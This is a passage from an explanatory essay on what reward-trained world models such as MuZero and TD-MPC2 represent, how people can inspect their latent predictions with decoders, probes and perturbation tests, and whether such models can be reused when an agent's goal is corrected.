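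MuZero's training enforces much less. Grimm and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of its loss and under a smoothness assumption, that lowering the loss also lowers an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. But the proof covers only the policy the agent is currently following, so a trained MuZero model has no guarantee of correct values for policies the agent hasn't tried. This fits the errors that He and colleagues measured. When Grimm and colleagues added a loss term for past policies, MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games improved by a small but significant amount.

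### The vase on the short route

Grimm and colleagues also considered a state with two parts, $x$ and $y$, where the values of all the policies in the set depend only on $x$. They proved that a model can then give $y$ any behaviour and remain properly value-equivalent. Their proof constructs a model in which $y$ jumps to the same value at every step, whatever really happens to it. They suggest the background of an image as an example of $y$, but it could equally be something that matters to people.

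Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. The short route takes two steps and is worth $0.9$, and the long route takes three and is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. In 5% of episodes, a vase stands on the short route, and the robot's first step along that route will break it. The reward doesn't depend on the vase.

Suppose the encoder maps "vase" and "no vase" to the same latent state. The model then predicts 0.9 for the short route and 0.81 for the long one, and both predictions are right in every episode. The robot takes the short route and earns 0.9. With a model that distinguished the two cases, it would take the same route and earn the same reward. MuZero's loss wouldn't penalise merging the two cases either, just as it ignored the drip stand in the corridor.

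The result depends on which policies we consider. A robot that took the short route only when the way was clear would have a value of 0.9 without a vase and 0.81 with one. A planner using the merged latent state couldn't represent that policy, but it wouldn't need to in order to maximize reward, as long as breaking the vase carries no penalty.

Now suppose the owner decides to charge 1 for breaking the vase. The breakage happens on the first step, so there is no discount. An engineer leaves the encoder as it is and trains a new network to predict the cost of the short route from the latent state. The network receives the same input whether or not there is a vase, so it has to give the same prediction $c$ in both cases. Its expected squared error is

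$$0.05\,(1-c)^2 + 0.95\,c^2$$

which is lowest at $c = 0.05$. The short route now scores $0.9 - 0.05 = 0.85$, which is still more than 0.81, so the robot always takes it. When there is a vase, the short route is really worth $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, and the robot would have done better by 0.91 on the long route.

If the vase is there with probability $p$, the merged model scores the short route at $0.9 - p$. It switches to the long route when $0.9 - p < 0.81$, that is, when $p$ is above 9%. A model that keeps the distinction takes the long route only when there is a vase, and earns on average

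$$0.9\,(1-p) + 0.81\,p = 0.9 - 0.09\,p$$

At 5% this comes to 0.8955, against 0.85 for the merged model.

| How often there is a vase | Route chosen with the merged model | Its average score | Average score if the model keeps the distinction | Episodes in which the merged model leads to a breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | short | 0.890 | 0.899 | 1% |
| 5% | short | 0.850 | 0.8955 | 5% |
| 8% | short | 0.820 | 0.893 | 8% |
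| 10% | long | 0.810 | 0.891 | none |
| 50% | long | 0.810 | 0.855 | none |

When vases appear in fewer than 9% of episodes, the robot breaks every vase it meets. Above 9%, it takes a detour in every episode, even when nothing is in the way. The owner can make the robot more cautious by raising the penalty for breaking a vase, but this only lowers the threshold and doesn't make the robot detect vases. With vases in 5% of episodes, for example, any penalty above 1.8 makes it take the detour every time.

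The fault would also be hard to find. The new network's average predicted cost of 0.05 is correct, so a check of its overall accuracy would find nothing wrong. More training data wouldn't help, because the two cases would still produce the same input. To find the error, somebody would have to compare episodes with and without a vase, and they would need information from outside the latent state to tell them apart.

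If the charge had been part of the reward when the encoder was trained, merging the two cases would have lost reward, because the short route would have been worth 0.9 in one and −0.1 in the other. In value-equivalence terms, the charge adds a value function to the set, so the merged model is no longer in the class. Yu and colleagues conclude more generally that a model's fidelity is well defined only relative to a stated set of policies and value functions. This is difficult for engineers because the relevant value function has to be in the set before training, and people often discover what they care about afterwards.

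### Rare outcomes can disappear into an average

A model can also lose information about rare harm without merging states. A value is an average, so a model can have the right values and still be wrong about how widely outcomes vary. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) shows this with an environment that has one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. Every policy has a value of 0 in both the environment and the model, so the model is properly value-equivalent. But with a discount of 0.5, an agent that always chooses $b$ gets a return that is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2 in the environment, and always 0 in the model. A risk-averse agent should always choose $a$, but in the model it has no reason to prefer either action.

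They proved that the problem is general. Planning with a properly value-equivalent model is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the goal depends on the average return alone. They also proved that, for goals that give extra weight to bad outcomes, planning with such a model produces a worse policy than the best one in some environments. The minimum shortfall depends on how much less weight the goal gives to good outcomes.

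One common way to plan cautiously is to maximise the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst 5%. In the vase example, that average is −0.1 for the short route and 0.81 for the long route, so a planner that does this would take the long route. It wouldn't need to know whether a vase was there, only that in 5% of episodes the short route brings a penalty of 1, and in the rest none. The engineer's network outputs only the average penalty of 0.05, and with that number alone the short route looks like a certain 0.85.

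Kastner and colleagues propose training models to match the whole distribution of returns, and they prove that an exact match is enough to plan optimally for any attitude to risk. Exact matching is generally impractical because a distribution can take infinitely many numbers to describe. Their practical version matches a chosen set of statistics and guarantees good planning only for the attitudes to risk that those statistics cover, so someone again has to decide before training what will matter. Even a perfect match wouldn't separate the episodes with a vase from those without one. A cautious robot could use it to avoid the short route, but the robot would then also take a detour in the 95% of episodes where the way is clear.

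### What trained networks keep

A network may still keep information that it could lose without losing reward. Apart from a small term that keeps weights low, nothing in MuZero's loss penalises an encoder for recording the vase. The vase is in the image, and information about it can pass through a network that has no use for it. VIBES adds noise to its latent state to counter this.

Experiments on other kinds of network suggest that training weakens unneeded information without necessarily erasing it. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes image classifiers trained to recognise one feature of a picture, such as its shape, when its texture and colour were irrelevant to the answer. The irrelevant features were harder to read from the trained network's layers than from those of an untrained network with the same design. They were easiest to read at the last convolutional layer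 and harder to read in the layers after it. A latent state usually comes from the end of an encoder, where this result would predict the greatest loss of unneeded information.

*Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) reports a more favourable result from a study of memory in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. When an object appeared, an example network represented its irrelevant features well, though less robustly than the relevant ones. But that network had been trained on many tasks that needed different features, so a feature irrelevant to one task could be essential for another. Training on a single task puts less pressure on a network to keep irrelevant features.

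*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking evidence that agents keep more information than the reward seems to need. It studies agents with no world model that learn only *Q-values*, the total discounted reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state. In a maze where only the exit earns reward, a Q-value shows whether a move brings the agent closer to the exit, but not which square the move leads to when several are equally far from the exit.

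Their theory describes when Q-values do determine the environment. If actions have random results, a single reward function may not be enough, even if we know the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor. A sufficiently varied set of goals, with at least as many goals as states, is almost always enough. In a finite environment without randomness, almost any single reward function is enough, because it gives each state a slightly different reward and so breaks the ties. The usual reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere is an exception. Breaking the tie for the vase would mean giving slightly different rewards to states with and without it, so the reward would then depend on the vase.

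Letcher and colleagues then extracted models from trained agents. Their method holds the Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until the model, the rewards and the Q-values are consistent with each other. One agent learned to move the fingertip of a simulated two-joint arm to four positions. Its Q-values were crude, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model was very accurate, with an error of 0.00012. The model was good enough to plan for a goal that specified the joints' speeds, although the agent's rewards had depended only on position. In a second task, driving a car up a hill, they trained one agent on position goals and another on speed goals. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics.

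These results fit with an earlier theorem that broad competence requires an accurate model, but they give little reason to expect a model to represent the vase. The speed of a joint determines where the arm will be next, so it affects value even though it isn't in the reward formula. The vase affects neither the reward nor the robot's later position. Letcher and colleagues limit their hypothesis to variables that depend on one another. Their agents also received the relevant variables directly as numbers, so no encoder could have discarded them.

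High reward isn't good evidence that a latent model is accurate. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that across 30 control tasks, TD-MPC2 could earn high reward with inaccurate latent dynamics. Accuracy tended to be lower on tasks whose states took more numbers to describe. This happened even though TD-MPC2's loss, unlike MuZero's, penalises such inaccuracy.

Even a weak trace of the vase in the latent state can raise the score considerably. Suppose a network trained on that state raises an alarm in 80% of the episodes with a vase and 10% of those without. With vases in 5% of episodes, an alarm means a 30% chance of a vase, which is above the 9% switch point, so the robot takes the long route. Without an alarm the chance is about 1%, and it takes the short one. Breakages fall from 5% of episodes to 1%, and the average score rises from 0.85 to 0.878, more than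 half of the way to the 0.8955 it would get with a perfect record of the vase. Value equivalence is consistent with a perfect record, a weak trace or none at all, so the only way to find out which a model has is to examine it.

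## Can a person inspect what the model predicts?

A person can read some of a task-trained model's predictions directly. MuZero outputs its predicted rewards, values and action probabilities as ordinary numbers, and anyone with access to the environment can compare the predicted rewards with the actual ones. The model's other predictions are in its latent states, which must be decoded into a form a person can read. Researchers have tried both kinds of inspection on MuZero and TD-MPC2. The directly readable predictions are accurate mainly over short sequences of actions that the agent itself would choose. Decoding often works, but it can miss facts that a latent state holds, and it can produce a convincing picture of facts that the state has lost.

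### Comparing predicted rewards with real ones

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down safely, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. In all three, the same actions from the same state always have the same result. For a state that an agent had visited and a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards $r$ that the environment gave with the rewards $\hat r$ that the model predicted:

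$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}\,\hat r_{t+k}\;\right|$$

To test a whole policy, they averaged the difference over the sequences that the policy would choose.

The first test used the agent's own behaviour, which had produced the model's training data. Errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The models were unrolled over exactly those lengths in training, so the test didn't measure predictions beyond the training horizon.

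He et al. then tested the model on behaviour the agent would not choose, by trying every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. They also saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Every model was most accurate on the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models badly misjudged later policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because different policies earn similar rewards over five steps.

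These errors mean that MuZero's model isn't value-equivalent even for the policy the agent is following. Value equivalence is defined for a stated set of policies, and the smallest useful set contains only that policy. The first test used that policy, in states it visits, over stretches no longer than those in training, and the predicted totals were still wrong. Value equivalence allows some wrong rewards, as the three-room model showed, but MuZero's loss penalizes them in these environments, so a model that fully met its training objective would have predicted these totals correctly.

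He and colleagues then measured how much the errors restrict planning. MuZero's search normally favours actions that the policy network rates highly. To make the result depend more on the model itself, they gave all actions equal ratings and replaced the value network's estimates with random playouts inside the model. This unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search with the true environment. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it "fails completely". With the policy network's guidance restored, searching the model improved on the policy network alone by a limited amount in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but brought no improvement in Breakout.

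This is partly because guidance keeps the search where the model is accurate. He et al. found smaller reward errors along the trajectories that the guided search simulated in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. An agent can therefore play well with a model that is wrong about most of what the agent could do.

An inspector is in a worse position, because the most useful questions are often about actions the agent rarely takes. If the hospital robot always slows down near beds, a question about what it would do to a patient's bed at full speed falls where even the model's reward predictions are least reliable. He and colleagues, who studied plain MuZero in three fairly simple environments, suggest that models trained to reconstruct observations, or to predict their own next latent state, might generalise better from little data.

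### Imagined states and observed states

Rewards are a small part of what a model might predict. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) plots the latent states themselves, for tasks simple enough to draw. In one task, MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and its position and velocity describe the state completely. The MuZero agent in the main plots encoded these as four numbers, which the researchers projected onto three dimensions.

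The encoder preserved much of the original structure, although every training target came from reward. It mapped the flat grid of positions and speeds to a curved sheet, stretched in some places and squeezed in others. The sheet ran from low-value states at one end to high-value states at the other. Two states with similar positions and speeds could lie far apart if the car needed a long manoeuvre to get from one to the other.

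De Vries and colleagues then traced one successful run through the latent space in two ways. For the first path, they encoded every real observation. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics network to predict the rest of the path from the same actions. Although both paths represent the same events, the predicted path ran through a completely different region. The researchers saw this repeatedly in other runs.

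MuZero's loss allows this because it never compares an imagined latent state with an encoded one. Suppose the hospital robot's encoder stores the number of steps to delivery in the first number of the latent state and sets the second to 0, while the dynamics network sets the first to 0 and stores the steps in the second. A prediction network that adds the two numbers gets the value right in both cases, so the mismatch doesn't increase the loss. But a person who had learned from encoded states to read the first number would read "0 steps to delivery" in every imagined state.

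Imagined states can therefore be useful to the agent even if someone who has studied only observed states can't read them. De Vries and colleagues tested their usefulness by "blindfolding" agents so that they had to act on imagined states between occasional observations. All the agents still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps. Most did worse with longer gaps, but one still solved it with gaps of up to 200 steps, in a test that ran each agent only once.

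That agent had an extra loss term that penalised the squared distance between each imagined latent state and the encoding of the real observation. This is essentially the latent term in TD-MPC2's loss. A second variant used a decoder instead. Both changes brought the two paths closer together, especially the first. Both variants learned MountainCar faster than plain MuZero, though all three reached the same final performance. In Cart Pole, which plain MuZero solved about 75% of the time, neither addition clearly helped, and both did worse at one intermediate strength. De Vries and colleagues suspect that the extra terms help most when rewards are rare.

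Training on the latent term doesn't guarantee that the paths will match. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* measures the mismatch as *latent rollout consistency*, which is 100% if the imagined states match the encoded ones and 0% if they are no better than always predicting the average. In Cart Pole, TD-MPC2 scored 97% ten steps ahead when it received the physical state as numbers, but only 30% when it received images. Across the 30 control tasks above, reward was uncorrelated with consistency 30 steps ahead ($\rho = -0.11$). On most tasks with a simulated walker, TD-MPC2 earned close to the maximum reward even though its consistency was near zero.

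Another experiment in the same paper suggests how an agent manages this. With TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks removed, the planner used only the latent dynamics and scored each imagined state by its distance from a goal. Models that received the physical state scored around 900 out of 1,000, about as well as the full agent, once the planner looked 20 to 50 steps ahead. Models that received images reached only about 550 on a pendulum task and 400 on Cart Pole. The removed networks had been compensating for poor dynamics. Much of what makes TD-MPC2's decisions good is therefore missing from the imagined future that an inspector would want to see.

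### Adding a decoder to MuZero

The most direct way to show people an imagined future is to turn it into pictures. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder on five games: Go on a 9-by-9 board, Gomoku (a game in which players try to place five stones in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Their loss adds two terms to MuZero's own:

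$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d \sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell^{d}\big(x_{t+k},\, d(z^{k})\big) + \lambda_c \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^{c}\big(h(x_{t+k}),\, z^{k}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the decoder, $h$ the encoder, and $z^k$ the latent state after $k$ imagined steps. The second term compares decoded pictures with real observations. The third compares imagined latent states with encoded ones, as in the earlier experiment on MountainCar. Guei and colleagues set $\lambda_d$ to 1 for the board games and 25 for the Atari games, whose images are harder to reconstruct, and used the third term only for Atari. For comparison, they trained a model for each game with $\lambda_d = 0$ and everything else unchanged.

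| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9×9) | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | average score | 358.9 | 383.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | average score | 4,528.7 | 3,732.8 |
| Pong | average score | 19.65 | 20.07 |

The decoder seems to have had no consistent effect on play. Its lead of 89 Elo points in Go corresponds to winning about 62% of games, but differences as large as those in the table could be chance variation between training runs. When Guei and colleagues tried other weights for the two extra terms, the Go ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 without any clear trend. With the third term switched off, for instance, doubling $\lambda_d$ from 1 to 2 lowered the rating from 1,089 to 947.

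The decoder did make training less stable. Large values of $\lambda_d$ caused occasional spikes in the decoder's loss, which seriously damaged both the agent's play and the decoded pictures. In the Atari games, the researchers had to limit the size of the decoder's updates to prevent these spikes. They also used small networks, with two or three blocks of layers compared with 16 in the original MuZero, and ran only 16 or 18 simulations per move in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a decoder would have equally small drawbacks for the strongest agents.

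The decoded pictures were most accurate in familiar situations. For positions from the end of training, the stones in the board games were in the right places and the outlines in the Atari games mostly matched, though the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred. Guei and colleagues then gave the finished models positions from the start of training, when the agents had played very differently. In the board games, blurry stones appeared on empty points. In the Atari games, bricks, ghosts and balls became faint or vanished.

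Pictures of imagined states also got worse the further ahead the model predicted. In Go and Gomoku, they stayed accurate for a few steps and were blurred after 20. The Atari pictures deteriorated faster, starting with small moving objects. To compare whole games, Guei and colleagues reduced each sequence of pictures to a path in a few dimensions. In the board games, the imagined path followed the real one closely even when the model was given only the opening position. In the Atari games, the paths matched only when the model predicted at most five steps ahead, the number used in training.

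### Looking inside the search tree

With a decoder, people can also look at the positions MuZero considers before it moves. Guei and colleagues decoded part of a search tree from Gomoku. For legal positions, the decoded board matched the real one. But the tree also contained illegal positions, such as one with a stone played on an occupied point. In another branch, the search continued after Black had won, and White also got five in a row. The decoded boards for these illegal positions were blurred, and an inspector could treat the blur as a warning that a position is unlike those the model was trained on.

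White's late five in a row did not change the predicted value, which still showed a win for Black. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the game ended, as MuZero's training is meant to ensure. So the board can be impossible even when the value, the only number the search needs from it, is correct.

Averaging gives the agent further protection. The search rates a move by the mean of the values at all the positions it has simulated beyond it. If the true value is $\mu$ and the errors are $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, that mean is

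$$\bar v = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

Individual errors may be large, but averaging cancels errors in opposite directions. In Go, Guei and colleagues found much smaller errors when they averaged values over 15 imagined steps, roughly the depth of a search with 400 simulations, than when they used single values. Averaging made no difference in Pong because the values were consistently too high or too low, but the errors stayed within a narrow range. Averaging also has limits. With thousands of simulations per move, play continued to improve in Go and Gomoku but got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, possibly because errors had accumulated along the deeper branches.

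Because the search averages over branches, no single branch explains a move. Suppose an inspector decodes the most-visited branch of the robot's search and finds a blurred corridor with a door in the wrong place. The error is real, but it may not have affected the choice. Likewise, a clear and accurate branch is only weak evidence that the choice was sound.

### How much a decoded picture proves

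A decoder that trains together with the model changes what the model learns. Its errors pass back into the encoder and the dynamics network, which then have to keep enough information to draw the picture. A MuZero with such a decoder is no longer strictly a task-trained model, and its clear pictures don't show what an ordinary MuZero would have kept. How much the pictures contain also depends on the loss weights engineers choose. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong with $\lambda_d$ at 15 or below and much better at 25 or above. Switching on the third loss term also made them markedly clearer.

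An engineer can avoid this by freezing the model before training a decoder. This leaves the latent states unchanged, but the decoder learns to draw whatever usually goes with them. Suppose the robot's encoder gives the same latent state to a route with a vase and a route without one, and vases appear in 5% of episodes. A decoder trained on squared error minimizes its error by drawing the average, so each pixel where the vase might stand moves 5% of the way from the floor's colour to the vase's, which looks like an empty floor. A decoder that draws sharp, realistic samples could be more misleading, since it might add a vivid vase to one picture in twenty, whether or not there was one. Neither decoder's pictures show whether this particular route has a vase.

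A decoder can also leave out something that the latent state still represents, which probably explains the missing ball in Breakout. An agent that averages 359 points must be tracking the ball somehow, because it loses a life whenever it misses. But the ball covers only a few pixels of a 96-by-96 image, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error. The ball's absence from the decoded image is therefore poor evidence that the latent state has lost it.

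An engineer can test whether the latent state keeps information about an object, such as a vase, by changing only that object in an image and checking whether the latent state changes. If the two latent states are identical, no decoder can recover the difference between the images. Any change in the latent state means that some information about the object remains, though it may be too weak or too mixed with other information to use.

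### Reading single facts with probes

Researchers use probes for a narrower purpose than decoders, to test whether they can read one particular fact, such as the speed of a cart, from the latent state. They freeze the model, run it on many episodes in which they know the true facts, usually because a simulator supplies them, and record the latent state at each step. They then train the probe, a small predictor, to work out the fact from the latent state, and test it on episodes it hasn't seen. They can train a probe to detect hazards in the same way if somebody has labelled them.

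A probe's score means little without comparisons. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) shows why in a study of IRIS and DIAMOND, two models that learn to predict the next images of Atari games. Both are trained to predict accurately, so the results illustrate the method but don't show what MuZero keeps. Zhang took 10,000 frames of Breakout and trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that.

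| What the probe reads from | Ball, left to right | Ball, up and down | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |

The near-perfect scores for the paddle are weak evidence of what the models learned, because a probe can read the paddle equally well from the raw image. The scores for the ball are more informative, because a linear probe can read the ball from the models' representations but not from the raw image.

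A failed probe also doesn't prove that information is missing. The ball is visible in the raw pixels, yet the linear probe on them scored −1.31. Similarly, in one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position, while a probe with a small neural network scored 0.91. A more powerful probe finds more, but it also does more of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model could easily use the information.

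Zhang tested whether IRIS uses the information the probes find by shifting its internal state in the direction that a probe associated with the ball or the paddle. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is some evidence that the model uses those directions. But Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether they showed the ball in the expected new place, and a larger shift in almost any direction might change them more.

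In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, probes read the current state well from TD-MPC2, Dreamer and a third model. Their position errors were mostly between 0 and 7% of those from a control probe trained on shuffled answers. Velocity errors were higher, at 3 to 22% of the control's, and models that received images did worse than those that received physical states. A single image doesn't show speed, so the encoder has to infer it from several.

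Probes can read the current state accurately even when the model's dynamics are poor. The same researchers showed this with a simulated planner that encoded the state perfectly but had random noise in its predictions. The probes still scored 1 while the reward fell. Applying probes to imagined states instead brings back the problem that de Vries and colleagues found. A probe learns from encoded observations, and imagined states can drift away from those, so an odd reading may come from an error in either the model or the probe.

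### Changing one action and comparing the results

A more direct test of the dynamics is to change something and compare the model's response with the real one. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, do this with actions. They take a moment in a simulated episode and run the simulator forward twice. The second run changes the first action slightly and keeps the later actions the same. The difference between the two outcomes is the true response, $\Delta$. They then put both action sequences through the world model, use a linear probe to turn the predicted latent states into physical quantities, and take the difference again to get the predicted response, $\hat\Delta$. Over many such trials, numbered $i$, the action-perturbation (AP) score is

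$$\text{AP} = \frac{\sum_i \|\hat\Delta_i - \Delta_i\|}{\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|}$$

This is the total error divided by the total true response, so trials where the change of action had a larger real effect count more. A score of 0 is perfect. A model that ignored the change would score 1, and a score above 1 is worse than ignoring it.

Suppose a slightly sharper turn takes the hospital robot 10 cm further to the left. If the model predicts 4 cm, the error is 6 cm, or 0.6 of the true response, and if it predicts 25 cm, the error is 15 cm, or 1.5 times the true response. Placing the robot half a metre too far forward in both runs doesn't add to this error, because the offset cancels when we subtract one run from the other.

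Gaggar and colleagues applied the test to TD-MPC2 on two robot-arm tasks, pushing a cube to a target and inserting a peg into a box. They kept the released encoder and retrained only the dynamics network, with 100,000 interactions from one of three sources: expert demonstrations, demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, or an even sweep of the workspace. The test covered 34,400 altered actions for each task. These are the results five steps after a change of size 0.2:

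| Training data for the dynamics | Push: state error | Push: AP | Peg: state error | Peg: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Demonstrations with noise | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Even sweep of the workspace | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |
| Real outcomes, read by the same probe | – | 0.37 | – | 0.19 |

The last row uses encodings of what really happened instead of predictions, so it shows how much of the error comes from the probe.

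Gaggar and colleagues report that adding noise made the predicted responses about 16% more accurate for pushing and 48% more accurate for the peg (14% and 46% using the rounded scores in the table). They argue that ordinary state error would miss this difference. The peg results support this well. The state errors of the first two models are within each other's uncertainty, but the model that had seen only expert demonstrations predicted the response to a changed action less accurately than if it had ignored the change. For pushing, state error also fell by about 15%, so the new score added little.

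The gap between the two models also depends on how far ahead they predict. One step after the change in the pushing task, the noise-trained model scored 1.31 and the model trained on plain demonstrations scored 0.76. After ten steps the scores were 1.31 and 0.97, again in favour of plain demonstrations. A single AP score isn't enough to certify a model. All these scores come from retrained dynamics networks, not the one released with TD-MPC2.

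A related experiment changed the latent state instead of the action. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained 35 TD-MPC2 models to swing up a pendulum, using seven settings. They first checked whether the models merely repeated stored experience by comparing them with a program that looked up the most similar recorded state. The models predicted the motion ten steps ahead more accurately than the program did, significantly so in six of the seven settings. With the default settings, the models scored 0.58 and the program 0.28, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no movement.

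Francisco and colleagues then altered the latent state and compared the predicted effect with the effect of the matching change in the simulator. Like Gaggar and colleagues, they measured the error as a fraction of the true response. After five steps, the average errors for the seven settings ranged from 0.84 to 1.05, so the predictions were hardly better than predicting no response. The averages ranged from 1.29 to 1.61 after ten steps and from 1.73 to 2.27 after 25. The models could follow a typical swing without responding correctly to a change. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the tests used unusually high speeds and a linear map to read the latent states. If the models represent the dynamics in a more complicated way, the map would have missed it.

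Both tests need to restart from exactly the same state, and Gaggar and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts theirs to simulation. Once the hospital robot has turned left, nobody can put every patient, door and trolley back to see what a right turn would have done. Engineers could build a simulated hospital, but the test would then cover only what they had put into it. The test would also score only what the probe reads. For the robot arm, that was seven numbers giving the positions of the gripper and the object and how far the gripper was open. If the probe doesn't read anything about the drip stand, a model can be wrong about it after every action and still get a perfect score.

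## Can the model be reused when the goal changes?

If people discover that they have given an AI system the wrong goal, they could train a new system from scratch, or keep what the old one has learned about its environment and change only its goal. Safety researchers like the second option because it would let them correct an agent without discarding its knowledge. But it works only if the model represents whatever the new goal is about, and a model trained on reward alone may not, as with the robot whose encoder merged the routes with and without a vase. In experiments, models trained without any task reward have transferred well to some new goals, while MuZero has transferred only weakly to new tasks. A theorem guarantees an accurate model only in agents that are already competent at a very wide range of goals.

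### Keeping the model and replacing the goal

Suppose the hospital wants its robot to collect used drip stands as well as deliver parcels. An engineer could freeze the encoder and the dynamics network, label some recorded situations with the new reward, and train a new reward network on them. The engineer would then train a new value network and policy on trajectories simulated inside the model. If the encoder doesn't record drip stands, or the dynamics network mispredicts what happens when the robot drives up to one, the fault will carry over to the new networks.

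*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues that this kind of reuse could be enough to align a very capable AI. Ruthenis imagines tools that let people read and edit the AI's world model while its plans and values stay opaque. He thinks a central difficulty in alignment is that people care about abstract things, whereas a training signal usually measures something shallow, such as a sensor reading. With a readable model, engineers could define the goal using concepts the model already contains.

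They could then fine-tune the AI towards that goal. Or they could discard everything except the model and train a new policy on it, which would prevent any unwanted goals in the old policy from surviving. With a better theory of agency, they might write a search algorithm by hand and run it on the model. Ruthenis suggests that the goal could also be corrigibility (the disposition to accept correction) or doing what the person giving an instruction meant, either of which might be easier to find in the model than "human values".

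Ruthenis gives two reasons to expect a readable model. The first is the *natural abstraction hypothesis* that efficient concepts are largely a feature of the world, so different minds should arrive at similar ones. The second is that many parts of an AI have to use the same model, so the model's concepts need a consistent format, which people might be able to decode all at once.

Neither reason shows that a particular concept will be in the model. In Ruthenis's example, an AI trained to drive a car would learn to notice heavy clouds, because rain affects driving, but would discard data about planes, because no driving decision depends on them. If its owner later wanted the car to follow a plane, the model would have no concept of a plane to use in the new goal. Ruthenis expects more general systems to discard less because their tasks affect one another. For instance, if an AI argues with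 someone while playing chess against them, an angry reply may explain a bad move.

In the comments, one reader objected that training determines which ways of describing the world a model leaves out, so people who want good goals in a model have to influence how it learns, not just read the finished model. Ruthenis agreed that an AI would learn only the levels of abstraction it had a use for, but expected concepts like corrigibility to be concrete enough to appear anyway, and acknowledged that the essay assumes the natural abstraction hypothesis. Another reader pointed out that even a strong version of the hypothesis covers only concepts that have a natural abstraction, that the AI has given enough capacity to learn faithfully, and that people can understand. This reader thought trees and dogs would probably qualify. A third was very optimistic about finding chairs in a model but very pessimistic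 about finding human values.

The point about capacity is the most serious one for task-trained models because it applies to simple objects as well as values. A drip stand is as natural a concept as a tree, but MuZero's loss doesn't train the network to represent a drip stand that doesn't affect reward. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about the form a concept will take if a model needs it, and a model trained for one task needs few concepts.

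Another commenter objected that two agents with the same concepts can have very different purposes. Ruthenis replied that the essay doesn't claim otherwise. A model can contain the concept of a paperclip without making an agent want paperclips, so people could keep the model and train a new policy for a different goal.

### MuZero on new levels and new tasks

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested how well MuZero performed when a game's layout and appearance changed but the goal stayed the same, and when the goal itself changed. They also tested whether MuZero did better with an extra *self-supervised* loss, which trains the model on observations and needs no reward.

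For new layouts they used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their levels automatically. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. On a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest, the averages were:

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning (no model) | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, also trained to predict as MuZero does | 0.45 |
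| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero predicting its own future latent states | 0.64 |

The contrastive loss trains the model to tell which observations follow from the current one. With it, MuZero needed only a third of the data to match the final score of plain MuZero. Self-supervision barely helped agents trained on only 10 levels, but it helped substantially with 100 or more. Even among agents that did equally well in training, those with self-supervision generally did better on new levels.

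To see what plain MuZero had learned, Anand and colleagues trained a decoder on its latent states without letting the decoder change them. In the game Chaser, the latent state held precise information about the character's current position but not its position five steps ahead. The version trained with reconstruction could still predict that later position. The character's position matters for reward, so MuZero had failed to learn something its task required. Anand and colleagues suggest that in complex environments, even the dynamics a task depends on may be hard to learn from reward alone.

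For new goals they used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as picking up or pushing an object. The agents trained on either 10 or 45 tasks, and then attempted tasks that were not among them, first without practice and then after 10 million steps of practice. These are the success rates:

| | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
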